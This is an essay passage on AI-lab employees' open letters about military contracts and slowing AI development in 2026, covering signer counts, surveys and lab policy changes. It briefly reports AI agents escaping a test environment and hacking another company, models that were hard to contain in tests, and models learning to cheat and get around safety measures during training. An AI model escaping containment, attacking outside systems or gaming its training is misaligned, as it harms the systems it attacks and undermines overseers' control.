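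The government responded by cancelling Anthropic's contracts and designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously given only to foreign companies. Staff at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in several letters and a court filing. The signer counts below come from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

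| Letter or filing | Who signed | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | Nearly 1,000 staff at Google and OpenAI | Both companies to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | OpenAI made a deal hours after the government punished Anthropic, and Google followed in the spring |
| Letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, February | More than 100 Google AI staff | The same two limits on Google's Gemini models | Dean signed the court brief below, but Google accepted broader terms |
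| Court brief, March | 37 staff at Google and OpenAI, including Dean | The court to side with Anthropic | A judge ruled for Anthropic in August |
| Letter to Pichai, April | More than 600 Google staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents | Google to refuse classified military work | Google went ahead with its deal |

Signers of the February open letter accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They said this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

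Labs deciding whether to refuse military work face a trust problem like the one in the race models. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival, as Google did with Maven, and the military gets the technology anyway. If every leading lab refuses, the Pentagon has a much stronger reason to accept their limits. The signers were therefore asking for something like a coordinated slowdown, but one that limits particular uses of AI rather than the overall pace of development.

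Rival companies can learn from a letter what each other's engineers think, but their executives aren't bound by it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted to enforce them by running its models only in the cloud and having researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. OpenAI then signed its own Pentagon deal, which seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. Altman later apologised, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

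*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by early May. In its agreement, Google states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

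One of these experts, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance. The louder staff protest at OpenAI may have won better terms, but it is hard to say how much the staff achieved, because customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. The ruling protects a lab that publicly refuses to allow a particular use of its AI, but the Pentagon can still buy from a lab that doesn't refuse. The government was expected to fight the ruling, and Anthropic had a second, narrower case pending in Washington.

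### Wanting to beat China and still refusing

The March court brief is the clearest example of employees using a race argument to defend limits on military AI. Its signers warned that punishing a leading American lab, which had insisted on such limits, would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Companies usually use this argument to oppose restrictions. The engineers were trying to persuade a judge, so competitiveness may not have been their main concern.

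Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried for two months to stop Google's deal and later left. In a heading in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that Google can work with Western democracies to "beat China" without giving in to every demand from Trump. The quoted phrase seems to be Google's justification for the deal, so Turner may be accepting the goal only for the sake of argument. Either way, Turner separates the question of whether democracies should lead in AI from the question of what a particular government may do with it, which Google's leaders had joined.

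Someone could also sign the February letter while wanting America to have the best AI in the world and the best-equipped army, because its signers rejected only two uses.

The signers of the April letter went further and asked Google to refuse all classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They also pointed out that Google can't see what the military does with a model on a classified network that has no outside connection (The Next Web, *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). An engineer who fears China could accept all these points and still think it more important that the American military has the technology.

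The Maven letter was the least compromising, because a company that stays out of "the business of war" can't help its country win a military race, no matter how dangerous the rival is.

### Why the surveys and letters seem to clash

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare answers about the same use of AI. RAND found that 71% of engineers were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and the February signers objected to AI killing people without human oversight. The most popular project in CSET's survey was predicting the weather, which none of these letters was about. The survey's battlefield project was a headset for soldiers, so it didn't measure willingness to build autonomous weapons.

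The 2026 contracts also differ from anything in CSET's experiment because they don't specify a use. CSET's participants knew what they would be building, whereas engineers who improve a general-purpose model can't know what the military will do with it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". An engineer in this position has to trust the military, and only a minority of CSET's participants trusted it to develop AI in the public interest.

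The number of signatures on a letter is a poor guide to how many people object. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has nearly 200,000 employees, so 1,000 signers would be only 0.5% of them. If its employees had the same views as CSET's sample, about 48,000 would have felt negative about Pentagon work. This is only an illustration, since most Alphabet employees aren't AI engineers, but thousands of employees could easily sign a letter even at a company where most are positive or neutral.

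Many people who object never say so publicly. CSET asked what participants would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. In the battlefield versions, the most common answer was to avoid working on the project. Across all versions, participants were least likely to consider resigning, joining a public protest or speaking out publicly.

On the other hand, the surveys may have missed some of the strongest objectors. Only 1.1% of the people RAND contacted took part, and RAND told them in the invitation email that the Pentagon was paying for the study. Engineers who wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon might have ignored the email, though others might have responded because they wanted to complain. CSET tried removing references to defence and national security from its invitation, and the response rate hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the mix of people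 who replied could still have changed.

Comparing the letters over time is also risky. The Maven letter had thousands of signatures, while the April 2026 letter had about 1,000 by early May, according to the DeepMind researcher. This doesn't necessarily mean that Google's staff had become more comfortable with military work. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining position. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them.

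Some of those who objected most have left. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. The research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October for the same reason. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that her concern was current military contracts, not an AI apocalypse. Opposition to military work therefore isn't a reliable sign that someone wants AI development to slow down, which is the subject of other employee letters. Resignations like Liguori's can also shift the average view at a lab by removing people who object to military work.

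Others are trying to gain more influence from inside. On November 12, two unions asked a British government body to allow a vote on union recognition at DeepMind, where staff object to the military contracts. About 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A ballot would include people who would never sign a public letter, but they might support or oppose a union for reasons unrelated to the military.

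## Employee letters on slowing down

Frontier-lab staff have also signed letters about how fast AI should develop and what labs should disclose. Only about seven signed the best-known letter of 2023, and more than 1,300 signed its 2026 successor within a week. But the 2026 signers agreed to much less than the immediate pause that the 2023 letter called for.

### The letters of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs didn't agree quickly. According to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, the signers blamed competitive pressure for the dangerous pace of AI development.

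The letter calling for a pause quickly gathered more than 1,000 signatures, but hardly any from frontier labs. *Request to AGI organizations*, a forum post from that spring, counted seven research staff at DeepMind, probably none at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. In the comments, readers wondered whether employers had told people not to sign, perhaps because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. One signer wanted governments to start thinking about regulation and might not have signed if a pause had seemed likely to follow.

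The 2024 letter was about disclosure. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Five of the 13 still worked at one of the two labs, and the four at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They wanted companies to:

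1. Stop banning or punishing criticism about risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter blamed "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and didn't mention a race. But Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, as saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. The letter made an exception for trade secrets, so a lab could agree to nearly everything it asked for without helping a rival catch up. An engineer who believed in winner-take-all could therefore have signed it happily.

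### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then speed up so much that no one could understand or control the results.

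The statement contains one request, for the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The signers said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown now. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and wanted the means to be ready if it did. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the careful wording is why so many people signed. The organisers wrote "pace" instead of "pause", separated preparing for a slowdown from starting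 one, and didn't spell out how bad things could get.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, was glad the statement existed but called it "softpedaling". He would have written that the world may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Zvi also preferred that sentence, but expected that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

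The organisers had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Zvi counted 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison soon reported 1,324. The total grew by only about 17% after publication, which suggests that the organisers had already reached most willing signatories privately.

Many of the signers were very senior. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

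OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement without having to change their positions. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and OpenAI had proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

### The reasons signers gave

Signers could add a comment. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in a file also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the full text of all 70 comments that were public on the first day. The organisers' site later had 76. Sorting the first 70 by the reasons people gave produces these counts, with some comments in more than one row:

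| Reason | Comments (of 70) |
|---|---|
| A race, or pressure from competitors | 21 |
| Losing control of AI | 18 |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks | 7 |
| The interests of the United States or the free world | 2 |
| None of these | 37 |

Some comments could fit more than one category, and another reader might get counts three or four higher or lower for the two largest. For example, the last row includes a Google employee's comment that capital markets alone must not shape AI, which could arguably go in the first row.

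Most of the 37 people in the last row wrote that AI is moving very fast, that countries should cooperate, or that it is sensible to prepare. Some wrote only a few words, such as "Seat belts and speed limits save lives".

Most of the comments about a race describe being trapped in one. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that Google was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Nine of the 21 people who mentioned a race also mentioned losing control of AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI combined the two, describing a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody is willing to leave on their own.

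Only three people mentioned China, and none argued for beating it. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily but was much more afraid of an arms race with China, in which both sides might take terrible risks. A Google engineer wanted to accept what he described as China's offer to collaborate on safety. The third hoped that people in each country would see that people in the other also want to slow down. Companies constantly bring up China when they lobby, but their employees hardly mentioned it here. People who think mainly about beating China were probably less likely to sign, which may explain some of the difference.

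Winner-take-all beliefs are even harder to find. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta included "irreversible concentration of power" in a list of risks. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, didn't want "one actor" to own the future, but worried that a badly designed slowdown would lead to that outcome. Nobody wrote that the first lab to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared the opposite, a race in which "no nation will win".

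The comments also show how much the signers disagreed about slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, for example, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and hoped it might never be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. But David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was afraid of every future he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown".

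Only about 6% of the first-day signers commented, and they probably have stronger views than those who just signed. The counts are therefore more useful for identifying which arguments circulate in the labs than for estimating how common each one is.

### What share of staff signed

Anthropic staff provided nearly half of the signatures, although OpenAI is almost twice as large. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi quotes, searched the statement's web page for each company's name on the evening of July 28 and divided the results by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

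| Lab | Signers in akrolsmir's copy | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share, from Trask's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |

Meta had 62 signers, but Trask didn't include a headcount for its AI staff. Zvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The Google figure is the least reliable, because the signers came from all over Google while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. Some signers work on Google Cloud or ordinary software, so the share at DeepMind must be lower than 1.9%. The 199 signers would be only 0.1% of everyone at Alphabet.

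For the other two labs, the share of researchers who signed may be higher than these figures suggest. LinkedIn's headcounts include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Some of them signed too, but most signers who gave a job title were technical staff. If, hypothetically, a third of Anthropic's employees were technical, at most about 29% of them would have signed, and that assumes nobody else did.

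Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. This fits Jacob Coxon's claim that they understand the stakes better than OpenAI's staff do, but it could also be because worried people prefer to work at Anthropic. Amodei's signing, when Altman apparently didn't, may also have made a difference, or the organisers may have had more friends at Anthropic. Many of the other 90% of Anthropic's staff may not have heard about the statement in time or may never sign anything, so not signing doesn't mean they opposed it.

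### Believing in a race and wanting to slow it

Every signer endorsed a text that describes intense competition between companies and countries, and also supported building the means for a coordinated slowdown. So someone who believes in a race doesn't have to oppose slowing down, and for many signers that belief was the reason to ask a government for help. This is consistent with the race models.

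Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, is the clearest example of a supporter who also uses the national-security framing. He wanted the United States to "maintain its edge" and not slow down while competitors advance, but he supported the statement provided that any slowdown would be international, enforceable and designed to keep nonparticipating countries from gaining an advantage. His position is very close to what the two-player example implies for a person with a large value gap.

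The statement is much weaker evidence about how common this combination is. Someone who believes in a race and thinks that any coordinated slowdown would help China had no reason to sign, and the list doesn't show how many such people there are. Researchers would also have to ask people who didn't sign to find out whether belief in a race makes support more or less likely.

The signers also had different priorities. Coxon signed in July and resigned from Anthropic in September because it was racing. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith signed and stayed at the company. Sofia Liguori signed too, and left DeepMind in October over its military contracts.

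### Objections to the statement

Critics most often complained that the signers were asking for something they could do themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The newsletter quotes a summary of one version: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". An ordinary engineer can reasonably answer that one person stopping work hardly slows a lab. That answer is less convincing from a chief executive or chief scientist, who, as the newsletter points out, could have proposed a date, some criteria or a coalition.

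John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate "even before" the government got involved. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the labs to set up their own pacing framework immediately in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two signers raised the obstacle that competitors who agree to restrict their products may break antitrust law. A government could remove that obstacle and check whether the labs were keeping their promises.

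#### Self-interest

Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, thought it outrageous for the two leading American labs to ask for limits on the whole sector. A slowdown could help the leading labs if it kept every company at its current level. Anthropic, which had one of the strongest models, also had the most signers.

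But 62 Meta employees signed, which would be strange if the signers mainly wanted to protect the leaders, since Meta was behind. Schulman also works for a much smaller competitor that such rules could hurt. Whether a slowdown favours the leaders would depend on its terms, and the signers didn't propose any. At least one signer, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, shared the worry about favouring the leaders. He called his support "conflicted" because he is firmly opposed to regulatory capture.

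The AI Daily Brief also warned that the public may take "competitive pressure" to mean that the labs don't want to stop making money while everyone else is making it. That reading is partly right, because a lab that slows alone would lose revenue as well as influence over how AI turns out. The statement can't show which loss matters more to its signers.

#### Cheap signalling

Most people gave up very little by signing. They promised nothing, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their employer. One critic at Google DeepMind accused the signers of showing off their morals without taking action. Coxon didn't have to give up anything to sign, but he lost his shares when he resigned.

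Still, a letter that is easy to sign can be useful if people are waiting for each other. Schulman said he signed to help create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in both the United States and China, could see that the rest also wanted to slow down. This matters to people who would slow down if their rivals did, but people who want to win no matter what can also sign, so a rival lab can't tell from the list which signers would keep a promise.

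The signal also reached only some of the people it needed to. All but 18 of the first-day signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so few, if any, can have come from Chinese labs.

#### Pressure from employers

Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), so staff might have signed to please their bosses. Some evidence points against this. Meta's chief scientist signed even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that the best protection against a few companies controlling AI was to give powerful AI to everyone. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers (267) were anonymous to the public, so signing was unlikely to impress their managers. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, so if the company did pressure its staff, most did not give in.

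More plausibly, employers made signing safe. In 2023, when neither company supported a pause, almost nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic signed. In 2026, after both companies had backed the option of a slowdown, 863 of their employees signed on the first day. Three of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed in 2026, by then as employees of Google or Anthropic. Some of the increase since 2023 must come from the milder request, larger workforces and faster progress in AI. But the number of signatures depends on both what employers will tolerate and what employees believe.

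#### Naivety about China

Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American labs slowed themselves down. Relations between the two countries were also poor, and the day before the statement came out, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism".

Catalini's question is a strong objection to a slowdown by American labs alone, but the signers asked for an international effort. Several wrote that it would fail without other countries. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the two governments should discuss the idea at their AI talks in September.

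AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the bolder reply that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. This can work only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models. If Chinese labs are three months behind and learn a lot from American models, a short American slowdown might not shrink the lead much. In a longer one, the Chinese labs would catch up with the best American models and could then continue with their own research.

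The signers may have been more naive about Washington. A reader of Zvi's article pointed out that employee letters work best when they pressure an employer, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated, and that the US government was unwilling to give an international body power over AI. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements like this one are very useful because they give officials political cover to act. One member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, backed the statement within a week, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

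### A conditional walkout

Two months before the statement, the forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge that would require a much bigger sacrifice from researchers. They would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same pledge. They could keep it by taking leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The idea came partly from the example of biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life" (organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

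The first step would be an anonymous survey on which versions of the pledge, if any, lab staff would accept. If enough people were interested, a website would check that each signer worked at a lab. It would keep names secret unless the condition was met, but publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab.

Under this condition, nobody has to walk out until enough people at rival labs have also committed, so someone who opposes a unilateral slowdown could still sign. The author thinks that even a pledge that never took effect would send a stronger message than an open letter, because it would show that people were willing to make a sacrifice. If hardly anyone signed, that would weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

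The pledge could still cost people little if they expect it to fail. For example, a researcher who sees a 5% chance of a three-month unpaid walkout has an expected loss of about 1.25% of a year's pay. Researchers might also withdraw as the totals approached N. The number who stayed at that point would be much better evidence of commitment than the number who signed at the start.

The author lists several barriers:

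- People could lose their jobs or damage their careers, and some couldn't afford months without pay.
- Foreign staff on H-1B visas who were fired would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
- Researchers in China might attract attention from their government and face worse consequences than losing a job.
- Nobody has a completely safe way to verify where people work without the risk that their employer finds out.
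- People may not believe that a walkout would achieve anything.

A commenter gave one reason for that last doubt. If progress depends more on computing power than on researchers, a lab could keep going without many of its staff. A walkout should also become less effective as AI does more of the research, and the author agrees that researchers may be losing their chance to have a big impact.

Requiring N people at every lab also means that the least interested lab can block the pledge. The provisional list includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the pledge had attracted the same people as "Pacing the Frontier", it would almost certainly have failed, however many people signed at Anthropic. But the same commenter estimated that the American labs they trusted least, along with DeepSeek, were only two to five months behind the leader, so if those labs were left out, the others could lose their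 lead in a long walkout.

The author asks whether Western researchers would still take part if the pledge left out Chinese labs. A survey could test this by giving randomly chosen staff one of two versions of the pledge, one whose condition includes Chinese labs and one whose condition doesn't. People who mainly fear a careless American competitor should find the two versions about equally acceptable. People who fear a Chinese victory should be much less willing to sign the version that lets Chinese labs keep working. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up.

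## What labs and their staff did when the beliefs were tested

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced conflicts between safety and keeping up with competitors. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, OpenAI paused part of its training, and senior people at both companies looked for ways for labs to slow down together. The companies also published some data that could help a competitor. Most of these decisions had several possible motives, many of them unrelated to winner-take-all beliefs.

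### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the safeguards that more capable models would need. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This committed Anthropic to pause even if its competitors did not, until it replaced the promise in February 2026.

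In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness over safety. It also thought that no company could implement some future safeguards alone. For example, RAND says the strictest security standard, which is meant to keep out the most capable states, is "currently not possible."

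Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This fear of careless rivals would make sense even if no lab could keep a lead for long.

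Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
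| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the situation in the last row, but the gap follows from the other rows. The promises resemble good strategy in the race models, where a leader with a long lead can be careful and a player with a moderate value gap should copy its rival. The situation in the last row is the hard case, and probably the most likely one, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close. That evidence is difficult to get when OpenAI so quickly matched Anthropic's Mythos model at hacking.

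Money could also explain the change. Anthropic went public nine months later, and investors would probably prefer a company whose own rules can't force it to stop. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". On the other hand, a company that cared only about money could have kept the promise and defined the safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Anthropic says it considered this and decided it would defeat the purpose.

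The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments again. If so, Anthropic's fear of careless competitors could help make those competitors more careless.

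On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings about the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. The racing accusation is harder to answer, because Anthropic defended the change by pointing to what happens to a lab that stops.

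The signatories include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is well known for wanting AI development to speed up. Some, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, work at other AI companies. No one listed on the statement's website gives a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the statement is evidence of outsiders' views of Anthropic rather than lab staff's views on racing.

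### OpenAI pauses alone

Six months after Anthropic decided that it couldn't promise to slow down alone, OpenAI slowed down on its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it did this because its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

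OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many experiments with Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. OpenAI's rules already required a pause once a model reached the critical threshold. This written commitment therefore seems to have had some effect, although smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

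Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI therefore slowed down unilaterally, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes this impossible. But the slowdown was small, since two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just over two weeks after announcing the pause.

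OpenAI may also have had reasons to pause other than putting safety ahead of winning. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that "safety is the product", because a company whose models hack other companies won't keep its customers. If that is right, OpenAI had to fix its security whether or not it was worried about a catastrophe. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident could have been very expensive.

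These motives can all coexist. A better test would be a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake OpenAI.

### Pachocki's argument for slowing together

Three days after the Astra release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier" (Pachocki, 2026). He also wrote that he doesn't think the research community should collectively accelerate this research greatly.

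Pachocki reasons here like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, making the choice that is best for his own lab while wishing that everyone could choose differently. But he also says that OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary, which a player in the simplest version of the dilemma would not do. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

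Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. This argument depends on rivals or criminals having powerful AI, not on anyone winning permanently, so someone who expected several strong labs to exist forever could also make it.

Axios reports two reasons to doubt that a coordinated slowdown will follow. Pachocki wants to coordinate with the US government, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Pachocki, who doesn't run OpenAI's lobbying, may well be sincere about wanting auditors.

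### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on November interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been very hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

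Some people in these debates suggest keeping the most advanced models inside the labs, but that wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down. Several researchers interviewed in 2025 expected that a lab might keep its best model to itself because the model gives it an advantage. A worried employee and a colleague who wants to win could therefore support the same decision, and nobody could tell their motives apart by looking at what the lab did. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

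The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve its security, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. These replies suggest that the companies partly accepted their employees' concerns, though neither agreed to stop. Mills's sources were also anonymous, and "many" could mean dozens of people or thousands.

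### A proposal for shared limits

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, and to raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Brockman had made a similar point in 2018, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

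Any limit needs a way to measure how capable a model is. Earlier in November, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of eight predicts the next piece of text about as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Each lab would commit not to train a model below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

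Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. The last problem could be serious, because models can learn to cheat and get around safety measures during reinforcement learning.

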